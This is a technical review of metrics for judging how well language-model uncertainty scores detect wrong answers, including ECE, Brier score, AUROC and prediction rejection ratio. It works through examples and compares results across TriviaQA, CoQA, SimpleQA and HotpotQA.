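| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC-Challenge | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC-Challenge | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

Qwen2.5-7B separated right from wrong answers equally well on the two datasets, but its ECE was five times as high on TruthfulQA. Gemma3-12B had a low ECE on ARC-Challenge, but its confidence was hardly better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

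A high ECE of this kind is also easy to correct. Shen used 200 questions kept out of the test to fit a logistic curve that converts stated confidence into corrected confidence (Platt scaling). This lowered Gemma3-1B's ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.687 to 0.030. AUROC stayed at 0.516 because the curve always rises and so keeps the answers in the same order. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every confidence by one constant, lowered the ECE only to 0.262. It cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%, so if a model always states more than 50% but gets fewer than half the questions right, its ECE must stay above 0.5 minus its accuracy. For Gemma3-1B, that limit is 0.245.

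The Brier score depends on difficulty too. If the model states the same confidence c for every answer and its accuracy is a, then

Brier score = a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

The best constant confidence is the accuracy a, also called the base rate, which gets a Brier score of a(1 − a). That is 0.048 on the easy set and 0.236 on the hard one. A Brier score of 0.10 is therefore good on the hard set but poor on the easy set, where stating 95% every time would score less than half that. Weather forecasters account for this with a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the base-rate score. A Brier score of 0.10 gives a skill score of 0.58 on the hard set and −1.11 on the easy one.

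### Rejection curves and the prediction rejection ratio

If a system refuses answers at random, the accuracy of the rest stays at a on average, however many it refuses. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is then simply a. A perfect score makes the system refuse all the wrong answers first. After it has refused a share r of the answers, the accuracy of the rest is a/(1 − r), until r reaches 1 − a and only right answers remain. From there the accuracy is 1, which adds an area of a. In total,

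perfect area = ∫ a/(1 − r) dr + a = a(1 − ln a), with the integral running from 0 to 1 − a

| | Easy set (95%) | Hard set (62%) |
|---|---|---|
| Area with random refusal | 0.950 | 0.620 |
| Area with a perfect score | 0.999 | 0.916 |
| Difference | 0.049 | 0.296 |

On the easy set, an uncertainty score that does no better than guessing gets an area of 0.950, and all the better methods fall within 0.049 above that. Even 0.950 is higher than the area a perfect uncertainty score gets on the hard set. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that process audio, reports the original accuracy beside each area so that readers can see how much the uncertainty score adds.

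The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) builds the comparison into the metric:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random refusal) / (area for a perfect score − area for random refusal)

PRR is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for guessing and negative for a score that does worse than guessing. An area of 0.98 on the easy set gives a PRR of 0.62, and an area of 0.80 on the hard set gives a nearly equal PRR of 0.61. Some papers plot the error rate instead of accuracy, which gives an area equal to 1 minus the area under the accuracy curve, as Liang and colleagues point out. PRR is the same either way because both differences in its ratio change sign.

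*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) describes this normalization as making the metric independent of base accuracy, which is true of the two end points but not quite of the values between them. For example, a simple score might flag 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The system refuses flagged answers first, in random order, and then the others.

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
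| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 24% | 79% |
| Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | 0.975 | 0.759 |
| PRR, whole curve | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| PRR, first half of the curve | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The flag works equally well on both sets by construction. PRR removes most of the difference in area but leaves a gap of 0.05, which reverses if the calculation stops once the system has refused half the answers. Papers differ on where to stop. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the whole curve, while *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) mentions reports that the part of the curve beyond 50% refusal produces artifacts. PRRs from two papers are comparable only if both used the same range.

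### AUROC and the spread of difficulty

AUROC is 0.75 on both sets because it measures how often a wrong answer has a higher score than a right one. Adding wrong answers of the same kind doesn't change that rate.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on the share of answers that are wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* lists it with AUROC and PRR as one of the three most common metrics that need no threshold. When wrong answers are the class to find, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the score flags. A useless score then has an AUPRC equal to the error rate. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) tested scores on claims in generated biographies. The model's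 probability for a claim had an AUROC of 0.60 in Arabic and 0.59 in Russian, but its AUPRC was 0.20 in Arabic and 0.74 in Russian, mostly because 17.4% of the Arabic claims and 58.6% of the Russian claims lacked support.

Although the share of errors alone doesn't move AUROC, the way difficulty varies from question to question does. Imagine an ideal score that equals the model's exact chance of answering each question correctly. If that chance is 0.8 for every question, all the scores are the same and AUROC is 0.5. Now let half the questions have a chance of 1.0 and the other half 0.6. Accuracy is again 0.8, but out of 100 answers we expect 50 right ones from the first half, and 30 right and 20 wrong ones from the second. A wrong answer always comes from the second half. The right answer it is paired with comes from the first half in 50 of 80 cases, which the score ranks correctly, and from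 the second half in 30 of 80, which is a tie:

AUROC = 50/80 + ½ × 30/80 = 0.81

The score is ideal and perfectly calibrated in both cases, but it separates correct from incorrect answers less well when the questions are similar in difficulty. Even if the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, AUROC only reaches 0.83. To do better, a score has to use information about the particular answer, such as how it compares with the model's other answers to the same question.

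Pooling datasets increases the spread of difficulty. Suppose a score depends only on whether a question comes from the easy or the hard set. Its AUROC is 0.5 on each set separately, but 0.74 on the two combined. A high AUROC on a mixed collection can therefore come largely from separating easy types of question from hard ones. The same can happen within a dataset that mixes yes/no questions with harder free-text ones.

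Real datasets usually differ in the kinds of errors models make as well as the share. Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors decline much faster than self-consistent ones as models get larger. With a stronger model or an easier dataset, most of the remaining errors may therefore be ones that sampling can't detect, so AUROC can fall while accuracy rises.

### Noise when there are few errors

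An AUROC based on 25 errors is imprecise even if the dataset has hundreds of questions. In 1982, James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for estimating its standard error. For an AUROC of A, with w wrong and r right answers,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (w × r)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A), and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q₁ is the chance that two random wrong answers both have higher uncertainty scores than one random right answer. Q₂ is the chance that one random wrong answer has a higher score than two random right ones. The two expressions assume that the scores follow a particular distribution, and swapping the roles of right and wrong answers gives a second, equally plausible estimate. With an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.60 and Q₂ is 0.64.

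| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and right answers | 25 and 475 | 190 and 310 |
| Standard error | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| Standard error with roles exchanged | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Approximate 95% range (larger standard error) | 0.64 to 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

The easy set still has 11,875 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, but they all use the same 25 wrong answers. A researcher would need about 3,000 easy questions to match the precision of the hard set.

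The gap between two methods is usually less noisy than these figures suggest, because both methods score the same answers and a lucky sample tends to help both. If their AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5 from sample to sample, the gap has the same standard error as a single AUROC. If the correlation is 0.8, the gap's standard error is about 0.6 times as large. A gap is convincing if it is at least about twice its standard error. With 500 questions and a correlation of 0.8, that is 0.05 to 0.07 on the easy set and about 0.03 on the hard one. Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling their questions many times and recomputing the gap each time.

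Many published gaps are smaller than that. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods on TriviaQA with DeepSeek-V3, and the best five had AUROCs between 0.571 and 0.582. Evidential semantic entropy beat ordinary semantic entropy on TriviaQA by 0.015 with one model and 0.018 with another, and these gaps would also be too small to trust on 500 questions. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues' count of wins over 40 experiments is better evidence for their method than either gap.

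Having few right answers causes the same problem. Ou and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without writing out its reasoning. For 14 of the 16 methods, the areas under the rejection curves were around 0.02, which suggests that only 2% or 3% of the scored answers were right. Six sampling-based methods had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.46, each with a reported margin of about 0.04. With about 30 right answers among GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.05, so the differences between those six methods are too small to rank them.

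Larger gaps are easier to distinguish from noise. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, asking the model whether its answer was true had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.757 for the degree score. A gap of 0.10 would be convincing on 500 questions with 190 errors, and probably even with 25 errors if the two methods' results were well correlated.

### How two large comparisons choose among the metrics

Vashurin and colleagues chose PRR as the main metric for LM-Polygraph, a benchmark and software package that runs many uncertainty methods under the same conditions. They object to AUROC because it requires every answer to be marked right or wrong, a problem unrelated to difficulty. A researcher who grades answers on a scale has to choose a cut-off, which they say is often arbitrary and makes papers hard to compare. PRR can use the grades directly. On CoQA and TriviaQA, they graded answers with AlignScore,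 a model that rates how well a text supports a statement. With such grades, the curve shows average quality instead of accuracy, and the perfect score sorts answers by quality, so the formula a(1 − ln a) no longer applies. The tables give "PRR 50%", apparently the version that stops at half.

The benchmark's question-answering part uses CoQA, TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, with up to 2,000 questions from most of them. These are some of the PRRs for Stable LM 2 12B, a model without instruction training:

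| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Mean PRR | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 8.88 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 7.38 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 14.50 |
| Degree score (entailment model) | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 8.25 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 6.25 |

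(Claim-conditioned probability checks how much of the probability at each word goes to alternatives that would keep the meaning.)

The degree score's PRR was far higher on TriviaQA than on CoQA, although average answer quality was similar (0.69 and 0.77). With Mistral 7B, the PRRs were 0.67 and 0.35, and the average qualities were 0.74 and 0.79. Average difficulty therefore explains little of the difference in PRR. The spread of difficulty and the way AlignScore grades conversational answers might each explain some of it.

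The best method also depends on the dataset. On MMLU, where the answer is a letter, the probability of that letter did much better than the sampling methods. Verbalized confidence from GPT-4o-mini, where the model listed several guesses and then gave its confidence in a second step, had a PRR of 0.44 on MMLU, against 0.29 to 0.32 for the methods that compare samples. On CoQA its PRR was only 0.19, while most of those methods scored 0.31 to 0.36. The ranking also changes with answer length. Over all tasks and both base models, the answer's probability had a PRR of 0.71 for answers of one or two characters and 0.26 for the longest ones, while the PRR of the degree score barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.63.

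The way scores are averaged can also change which method comes first. The two probability-based methods lead the table by mean PRR, but word overlap leads by mean rank, because it was far behind only on MMLU and ranks don't reflect the size of a gap. Switching between AUROC and AUPRC, which both measure ranking, had less effect in the biography test. Claim-conditioned probability was first or tied for first by both metrics in all five combinations of model and language, and only the places below it changed.

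Ou and colleagues chose breadth over a single metric. They compared 21 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, with seven metrics in three groups:

- For ranking, they used AUROC, AUPRC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve.
- For calibration, they used ECE, the largest gap in any one bin, and the Brier score.
- For what they call coverage, they used the area under the error version of the rejection curve.

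The last metric is 1 minus the accuracy-rejection area, and in the tables the two add up to 1, apart from rounding. The overall ranking averages all seven metrics, so it counts the same result twice.

When the models answered without reasoning first, the degree score and EigV, a related graph score that estimates the number of distinct meanings, were among the best methods in ranking, coverage and calibration. The number of semantic sets was among the best only in ranking and coverage, and the answer's probability only in calibration. A method's results on different metrics can differ more for a single model and dataset. Asking Qwen3-4B whether its answer was true gave the highest AUROC of 16 methods on TriviaQA but the third-worst ECE, 0.53. With DeepSeek-V3 on the same dataset, eccentricity, which measures how far the sampled answers lie from their common center, had the lowest ECE of seven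 methods, 0.03, but an AUROC of 0.48, slightly below chance. Its Brier score was 0.18, the same as a constant confidence of about 76% would get if about 76% of the answers were correct.

The calibration figures also contain errors. ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score for the same confidences, but for eccentricity with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the tables list an ECE of 0.43 and a Brier score of 0.029 (square root 0.17). On TriviaQA, eccentricity had AUROCs of 0.26 to 0.37 with the four smaller models, although it was one of the better methods in LM-Polygraph. The score's sign was probably reversed. The degree score's lead in ranking doesn't depend on these figures and is consistent with LM-Polygraph's results on TriviaQA.

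## Short answers in TriviaQA and conversational answers in CoQA

In the LM-Polygraph tests, the degree score was much better at detecting errors on TriviaQA than on CoQA, although the models answered about equally well on both. The same gap has appeared since 2023, when Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on the two datasets. Much of it probably arises because most TriviaQA questions require the model to recall a name, while CoQA questions require a reply about a text in the prompt.

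### How researchers built the two datasets

Joshi and colleagues collected the TriviaQA questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, where enthusiasts had written them for other people to answer. They then looked for the answers in Bing search results and in Wikipedia articles about things named in each question. After discarding documents without the answer, they had 95,956 questions and 662,659 documents. The questions average 14 words and often contain several clues. One question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organized their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City.

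In a sample of 200 TriviaQA answers, 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles. About a third of those titles named people and a quarter named places. Titles make answers easier to mark, because Wikipedia lists alternative names for its articles and Joshi and colleagues accept any of them. The few answers that are numbers or ordinary phrases have only one accepted form.

The human score on TriviaQA, 79.7% with Wikipedia documents and 75.4% with web pages, measures how well a single annotator could answer from the documents. The annotator abstained when the documents lacked the necessary facts, and this missing evidence accounts for much of the shortfall from 100%. A model that gets 85% right from memory has therefore not beaten a person at the same task.

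For CoQA, Reddy and colleagues paired crowd workers to chat about a passage that both could see. One worker asked questions and got a warning when reusing a word from the passage. The other highlighted the words that supported the answer, then edited them into a natural reply. This produced 127,000 questions on 8,399 passages, or about 15 per passage. The passages average 271 words and come from children's stories, literature, school English exams, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and science articles.

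CoQA answers average 2.7 words. About 29% are names, 20% are other noun phrases, 20% are "yes" or "no", and 10% are numbers. The questions are also short, averaging 5.5 words, because they rely on earlier turns. In a sample of 150 questions, half contained a word such as "he" or "it" that referred to an earlier turn. Another fifth, such as "Where?", depended on the conversation without containing such a word.

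Reddy and colleagues measured this dependence by giving people 300 questions of one or two words. The score is word overlap with the reference answers, on a scale up to 100:

| Earlier turns shown | Human score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.9 |
| One | 79.8 |
| Two | 85.3 |
| All | 86.4 |

The human score over the whole test set is 88.8. Some of the remaining disagreement is only about wording. When the question is whether Jenny liked her new room, "yes" and "she loved it" are both right but have no words in common.

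### The 2023 results

Kuhn and colleagues used about 8,000 questions from each dataset and OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. Their TriviaQA prompt left out the documents and began with ten solved trivia questions, which showed the model that it should reply with a bare name. The CoQA prompt contained the passage and the earlier turns with their reference answers, so a mistake on one question could not spoil the next. For each question, they graded one highly probable answer and sampled ten others for the uncertainty scores. These are the results for the largest model:

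| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Average number of meanings when the graded answer was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of meanings when it was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of the number of meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| AUROC of entropy without grouping, adjusted for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |

CoQA's 8,000 development questions provide less evidence than 8,000 independent questions would. They come from only 500 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong.

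Every uncertainty score in the table did better on TriviaQA, the harder dataset. A higher error rate doesn't by itself change AUROC, but right and wrong answers were easier to tell apart on TriviaQA, where questions with wrong answers had on average 2.0 more meanings than those with right answers. The difference on CoQA was 0.5.

The averages also give a minimum for how often all the samples for a CoQA question agreed. Every question has at least one meaning, so an average of 1.27 means that at most 27% of the correctly answered questions had more than one, and at least 73% had exactly one. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 23% for the wrongly answered questions. Counting meanings can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones among these single-meaning questions. On TriviaQA, the minimum is only 11% for correctly answered questions and zero for wrongly answered ones.

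The two tasks make this pattern likely. A model that doesn't know a name can guess from thousands. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model asked about the lead singer of the Stylistics (Russell Thompkins) gave ten different names, including Darius Rucker and Steve Winwood. A CoQA passage mentions only a few people, so a model that misreads it may well pick the same wrong one every time. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer to repeat.

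Kuhn and colleagues are inconsistent about which dataset is harder. They call TriviaQA more challenging, but when semantic entropy beats the number of meanings by a larger margin on CoQA, they attribute this to CoQA's "difficulty". In an appendix they describe CoQA as significantly harder, with lower accuracy. In their results, however, the model was less accurate on TriviaQA under every marking rule they tried. Even when only exact matches counted, it got 39.4% right on TriviaQA and 64.6% on CoQA.

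Ties are a more likely reason that semantic entropy's lead over the number of meanings was larger on CoQA (0.11) than on TriviaQA (0.04). Whenever all ten samples share one meaning, the number of meanings is 1, so those questions tie. Their semantic entropy scores can still differ, because the 2023 paper's estimate averages the negative log probabilities of the groups without first rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The score therefore varies with how probable the sampled answers were.

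### The gap at equal accuracy

Lin and colleagues tested four models on both datasets, sampling 20 answers per question and using GPT-3.5 to judge correctness. They scored every sampled answer, so the accuracies below are averages over samples. The degree score here is the version for individual answers and uses similarities from an entailment model.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Accuracy, CoQA | AUROC of degree, TriviaQA | AUROC of degree, CoQA | AUROC of semantic entropy, TriviaQA | AUROC of semantic entropy, CoQA |
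|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 25.8% | 53.8% | 0.928 | 0.841 | 0.862 | 0.717 |
| LLaMA | 61.2% | 62.5% | 0.946 | 0.849 | 0.766 | 0.733 |
| LLaMA2 | 76.2% | 78.7% | 0.894 | 0.768 | 0.898 | 0.730 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.4% | 79.8% | 0.805 | 0.694 | – | – |

LLaMA was almost equally accurate on the two datasets, but the AUROC of the degree score was 0.10 higher on TriviaQA. GPT-3.5 was less accurate on CoQA, and the AUROC was lower there too. The gap therefore doesn't depend on TriviaQA having more errors. Counting meanings was again weakest on CoQA, where its AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.52, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.75 on TriviaQA.

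Part of the gap may come from labelling errors, which pull AUROC towards 0.5 when they are random. The judge agreed with a human check on 98% of TriviaQA answers but only 91% of CoQA answers, and Kuhn and colleagues' marking by word overlap showed a similar difference. Running TriviaQA with and without its documents would help separate the causes, because the questions and accepted answers would stay the same.

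The AUROCs above 0.9 are also partly due to the sampling temperature. OPT and LLaMA answered at a temperature of 1, which produces some answers that resemble none of the others. These are usually wrong, and the degree score easily identifies them. Semantic entropy can't identify them because it gives all 20 answers to a question the same score. With LLaMA2, which ran at a temperature of 0.6, semantic entropy did about as well as the degree score on TriviaQA.

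LLaMA's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from about 62% when it answered every question to around 90% when it refused the half with the most uncertain answers. A few samples were enough for most of the gain. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 0.858 with three samples and 0.889 with 20, compared with 0.612 for random refusal. On CoQA the corresponding figures were 0.816, 0.846 and 0.625.

### Why dividing by length matters on CoQA

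An answer's probability falls with every added word, so scores that use it tend to rate long answers as more uncertain. Length normalization corrects for this by averaging the log probabilities of the words instead of adding them:

normalized score = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | earlier words, question)

Here N is the number of words and sᵢ is the i-th word.

Kuhn and colleagues found that length normalization had a large effect on entropy's AUROC on CoQA, where answers range from single words to clauses, but no effect on TriviaQA. Nearly all TriviaQA answers are one word or a very short phrase, so normalization divides every score by about the same number and leaves their order unchanged. When a TriviaQA question calls for a name, an unusually long answer can even be a useful warning, and normalization discards that information by removing the penalty for length.

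Normalization has a cost, as some invented answers about Jessica's birthday visitors, from a CoQA passage, show:

| Answer | Probability of each word | Total (−ln) | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Annie, Melanie and Josh | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Annie | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Her granddaughter Annie was coming over | 0.3 for "Annie", 0.98 for the others | 1.30 | 0.22 |

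The correction works in the first two rows, where the model is equally sure of each word and the scores are now equal. In the last row, the model is as unsure of the name as in the third row, but five easy words mask that uncertainty in the score. Kuhn and colleagues note that normalization has little theoretical justification, despite its success in practice.

### What the entailment model needs to see

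The meaning of a short answer can depend on the question. "She did" means "yes" in reply to "Did Jenny like her new room?" but identifies who broke the vase in reply to "Who broke the vase?". Lin and colleagues followed Kuhn and colleagues in giving the entailment model the question with each answer.

Lin and colleagues gave their entailment model the current question and the two answers, but not the passage. This is enough on TriviaQA, where each question makes sense alone, but often not on CoQA. If the question is "Who?" and the answers are "Melanie" and "her daughter", the entailment model needs the passage to tell that they are the same person. Without it, the two answers can end up in different groups, which raises the entropy even though the language model answered correctly both times.

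Putting the whole passage in front of both answers would fix this example, but the two texts would share some 270 words and differ in one or two, and an entailment model might fail to detect the difference. Adding the last two turns of the conversation instead seems a sensible compromise, because people needed little more than that to understand CoQA's shortest questions. It would still miss facts that appear only in the passage.

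The entailment model is most useful when the same answer can take many forms. One model answered the question "How was he traveling then?" with "by foot", "on foot", "walking" and "with his own feet". These answers disagree when scored by shared words, although they all mean the same thing.

Questions that begin with "why" cause the opposite problem. When Lin and colleagues' model was asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, its ten answers included fleas, returning soldiers and the lack of a cure. None of these contradicts the others, so a similarity score based on the absence of contradiction suggested low uncertainty. A score based on entailment correctly suggested high uncertainty, because none of the explanations implies the others. Entailment gave the best results overall of the three ways Lin and colleagues compared answers.

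Grouping also depends on the sampled answers making sense. At a temperature of 1.5 on CoQA, many of the answers that Kuhn and colleagues sampled were meaningless combinations of words from the passage. In a hand check of 100 grouping decisions, the entailment model was right only 61% of the time, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. At that temperature, semantic entropy did worse than length-normalized entropy, which doesn't group answers. A temperature of 0.5 worked best on both datasets.

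Newer models cause a milder version of the same problem because they tend to answer in a full sentence where OPT gave a name. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (*Beyond Semantic Entropy*, 2025) argue that semantic entropy is less effective on such answers because it ignores how much the answers within a group vary and how far apart the groups are. They replace the groups with similarities between pairs of answers, and report better results with Phi3 and Llama3 on question answering, summarization and translation.

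### How later studies used the pair

Lin and colleagues chose TriviaQA and CoQA explicitly to follow Kuhn and colleagues, and LM-Polygraph and several other benchmarks include both. Elsewhere, TriviaQA has often stayed while CoQA has given way to other datasets:

| Study | Datasets used with TriviaQA | AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| *Inv-Entropy* | SciQ, Natural Questions, MMLU, GSM8K | 0.71 |
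| *CoE* | SQuAD | 0.67 and 0.69 |
| *Embedding Semantic Entropy* | SQuAD, Natural Questions, SVAMP, BioASQ | 0.79 |

(SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia passages, Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and SVAMP contains short arithmetic problems.)

Including Lin and colleagues' results, reported AUROCs for semantic entropy on TriviaQA range from 0.67 to 0.90. An AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA therefore doesn't show that a new method is better than older ones unless they were tested on the same model with the same setup. Small samples add to the spread. *CoE* (2026), which measures uncertainty across several models working together, used 200 TriviaQA questions, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04.

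Testing on TriviaQA alone can also overstate a method's performance. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.71 on TriviaQA to 0.61 on Natural Questions, 0.55 on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and 0.51 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. Other datasets sometimes give higher scores than TriviaQA. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), one model's AUROC was 0.79 on TriviaQA but 0.84 on both SVAMP and BioASQ. The count-based version gave almost the same AUROCs on all five datasets, so the model's probabilities added very little there.

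Replacing CoQA with SQuAD preserves the contrast between memory and reading only if the model is given the SQuAD passages. *CoE* treats TriviaQA as a test of broad recall and SQuAD as a test of finding the right words in a text. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 0.36 for SQuAD and 0.73 for TriviaQA. The model must have got most of the SQuAD questions wrong, which suggests that it answered them from memory too.

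### Harder questions that replace TriviaQA

TriviaQA was hard in 2017, when the best system that Joshi and colleagues tested got 40% right. By 2024, researchers building new factual benchmarks were calling it saturated, meaning the best models' scores are too high to distinguish them. High scores leave fewer errors for uncertainty tests to detect and make mistakes in the answer key matter more.

Joshi and colleagues examined 100 answers that their system had got wrong. In three cases the reference answer was wrong, and in three others the system's answer was valid but missing from the list of accepted answers. Since about 60% of all the system's answers were wrong, these faults affected roughly 3.6% of the questions. For a model that gets 11% wrong, as GPT-5-mini did in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, the same faults could account for a third of the apparent errors. Six cases are too few for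 a precise figure, and a lenient judge would accept some of these answers. But a good uncertainty score would give such answers low uncertainty, and its AUROC would fall when they were marked wrong.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a harder test with 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second person then answered each question independently, and it stayed only if the two people agreed. Wei and colleagues estimate from a further check of 1,000 questions that about 3% have faulty reference answers or other defects. GPT-4o got 61% of the questions wrong, so these faults could explain only about one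 in twenty of its errors.

*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for invented facts, also recommends SimpleQA as a replacement for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Several related datasets have followed:

- *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) applies the idea to short factual questions in Chinese.
- Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the original to 1,000 questions after finding wrong answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those it attempted.
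- *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of questions on topics that many users ask about. Wikipedia contains every answer, but models must reply without searching.

Near-duplicate questions also make uncertainty tests less informative. A model that doesn't know when one Colombian town was founded probably doesn't know when the others were founded either, so 119 such questions provide much less evidence than 119 unrelated ones.

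SimpleQA also lets a model decline to answer, which complicates comparisons between models. Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. An AUROC computed on attempted answers would cover about 1,070 questions for Claude 3 Haiku and nearly all 4,326 for GPT-4o. It would also exclude many of the questions on which Claude 3 Haiku was most uncertain.

Wei and colleagues tested two measures of confidence on SimpleQA and reported calibration curves but no AUROCs. When they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but all the models were overconfident. They also asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and measured how often the most common answer appeared. Accuracy rose with this frequency for every model. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so the frequency was fairly well calibrated even on questions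 the model usually got wrong.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports AUROCs on TriviaQA and on a dataset it calls CSQA. This is probably Chinese SimpleQA, since the paper lists it under open question answering and CommonsenseQA, which shares the abbreviation, is multiple-choice. With Qwen3-8B on CSQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.716. Semantic energy, which replaces the answers' probabilities with the raw scores the model computes before converting them to probabilities, reached 0.761. On TriviaQA, it improved on semantic entropy by more than five points. Raw scores help most when the sampled answers all agree and the entropy is zero, which is also the situation that made counting meanings difficult on CoQA.

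## Multi-hop questions in HotpotQA

Answering a multi-hop question requires combining facts, usually from two texts. Most questions in HotpotQA are of this kind. A model can make a mistake at any step, but consistency-based scores compare only the final answers, so they can miss earlier errors.

### How crowd workers wrote the questions

In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues found that crowd workers had difficulty writing sensible multi-hop questions from most sets of paragraphs. They therefore used Wikipedia's links to find suitable pairs, since an article usually has something in common with the articles its first paragraph links to. They limited the linked articles to hand-picked categories, because many unrelated pages link to an article about a country, for example. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read both paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that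 supported the answer. This produced 112,779 questions.

Most HotpotQA questions are bridge questions, where the reader must find one fact to know where to look for the next. In one, the reader must name the team that the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, plays for. The bridge is the player, Buddy Hield. The paragraph about the tournament gives his name, and the paragraph about him gives his team, the Sacramento Kings.

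For comparison questions, the workers saw two articles from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains. One example is whether the rock bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The answer is yes, because one paragraph lists three members of LostAlone and the other lists three founding members of Guster. Yang and colleagues included yes/no questions because some comparison questions can be answered from a single article. The article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but determining whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles.

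### Supplied paragraphs, search or memory

Researchers run HotpotQA in three ways:

- In the distractor setup, the model gets the two paragraphs it needs, mixed with eight others that a text search found for the same question.
- In the full-wiki setup, it must find the paragraphs among the opening paragraphs of more than five million Wikipedia articles. Some newer tests use a different collection of text.
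- In the closed-book setup, it gets no text.

A comparison question names both things to look up, while a bridge question names only one. In Yang and colleagues' tests, replacing the supplied paragraphs with retrieved ones cut exact matches from 43% to 20% on bridge questions, but only from 49% to 44% on comparison questions.

The setup still matters a great deal for many current models. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 204 bridge questions, with and without a tool for searching 553 million documents. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested an older model on 500 HotpotQA questions of both types, with and without a single Wikipedia search.

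| Model | Questions | Accuracy, closed-book | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 204 bridge | 89.7% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 204 bridge | 36.8% | 65.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 204 bridge | 27.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 mixed | 28.6% | 41.0% |

Gemma did better than Qwen in the closed-book setup but worse with search. GPT-6.1 Sol made only about 21 errors closed-book and 11 with search, too few to estimate AUROC precisely.

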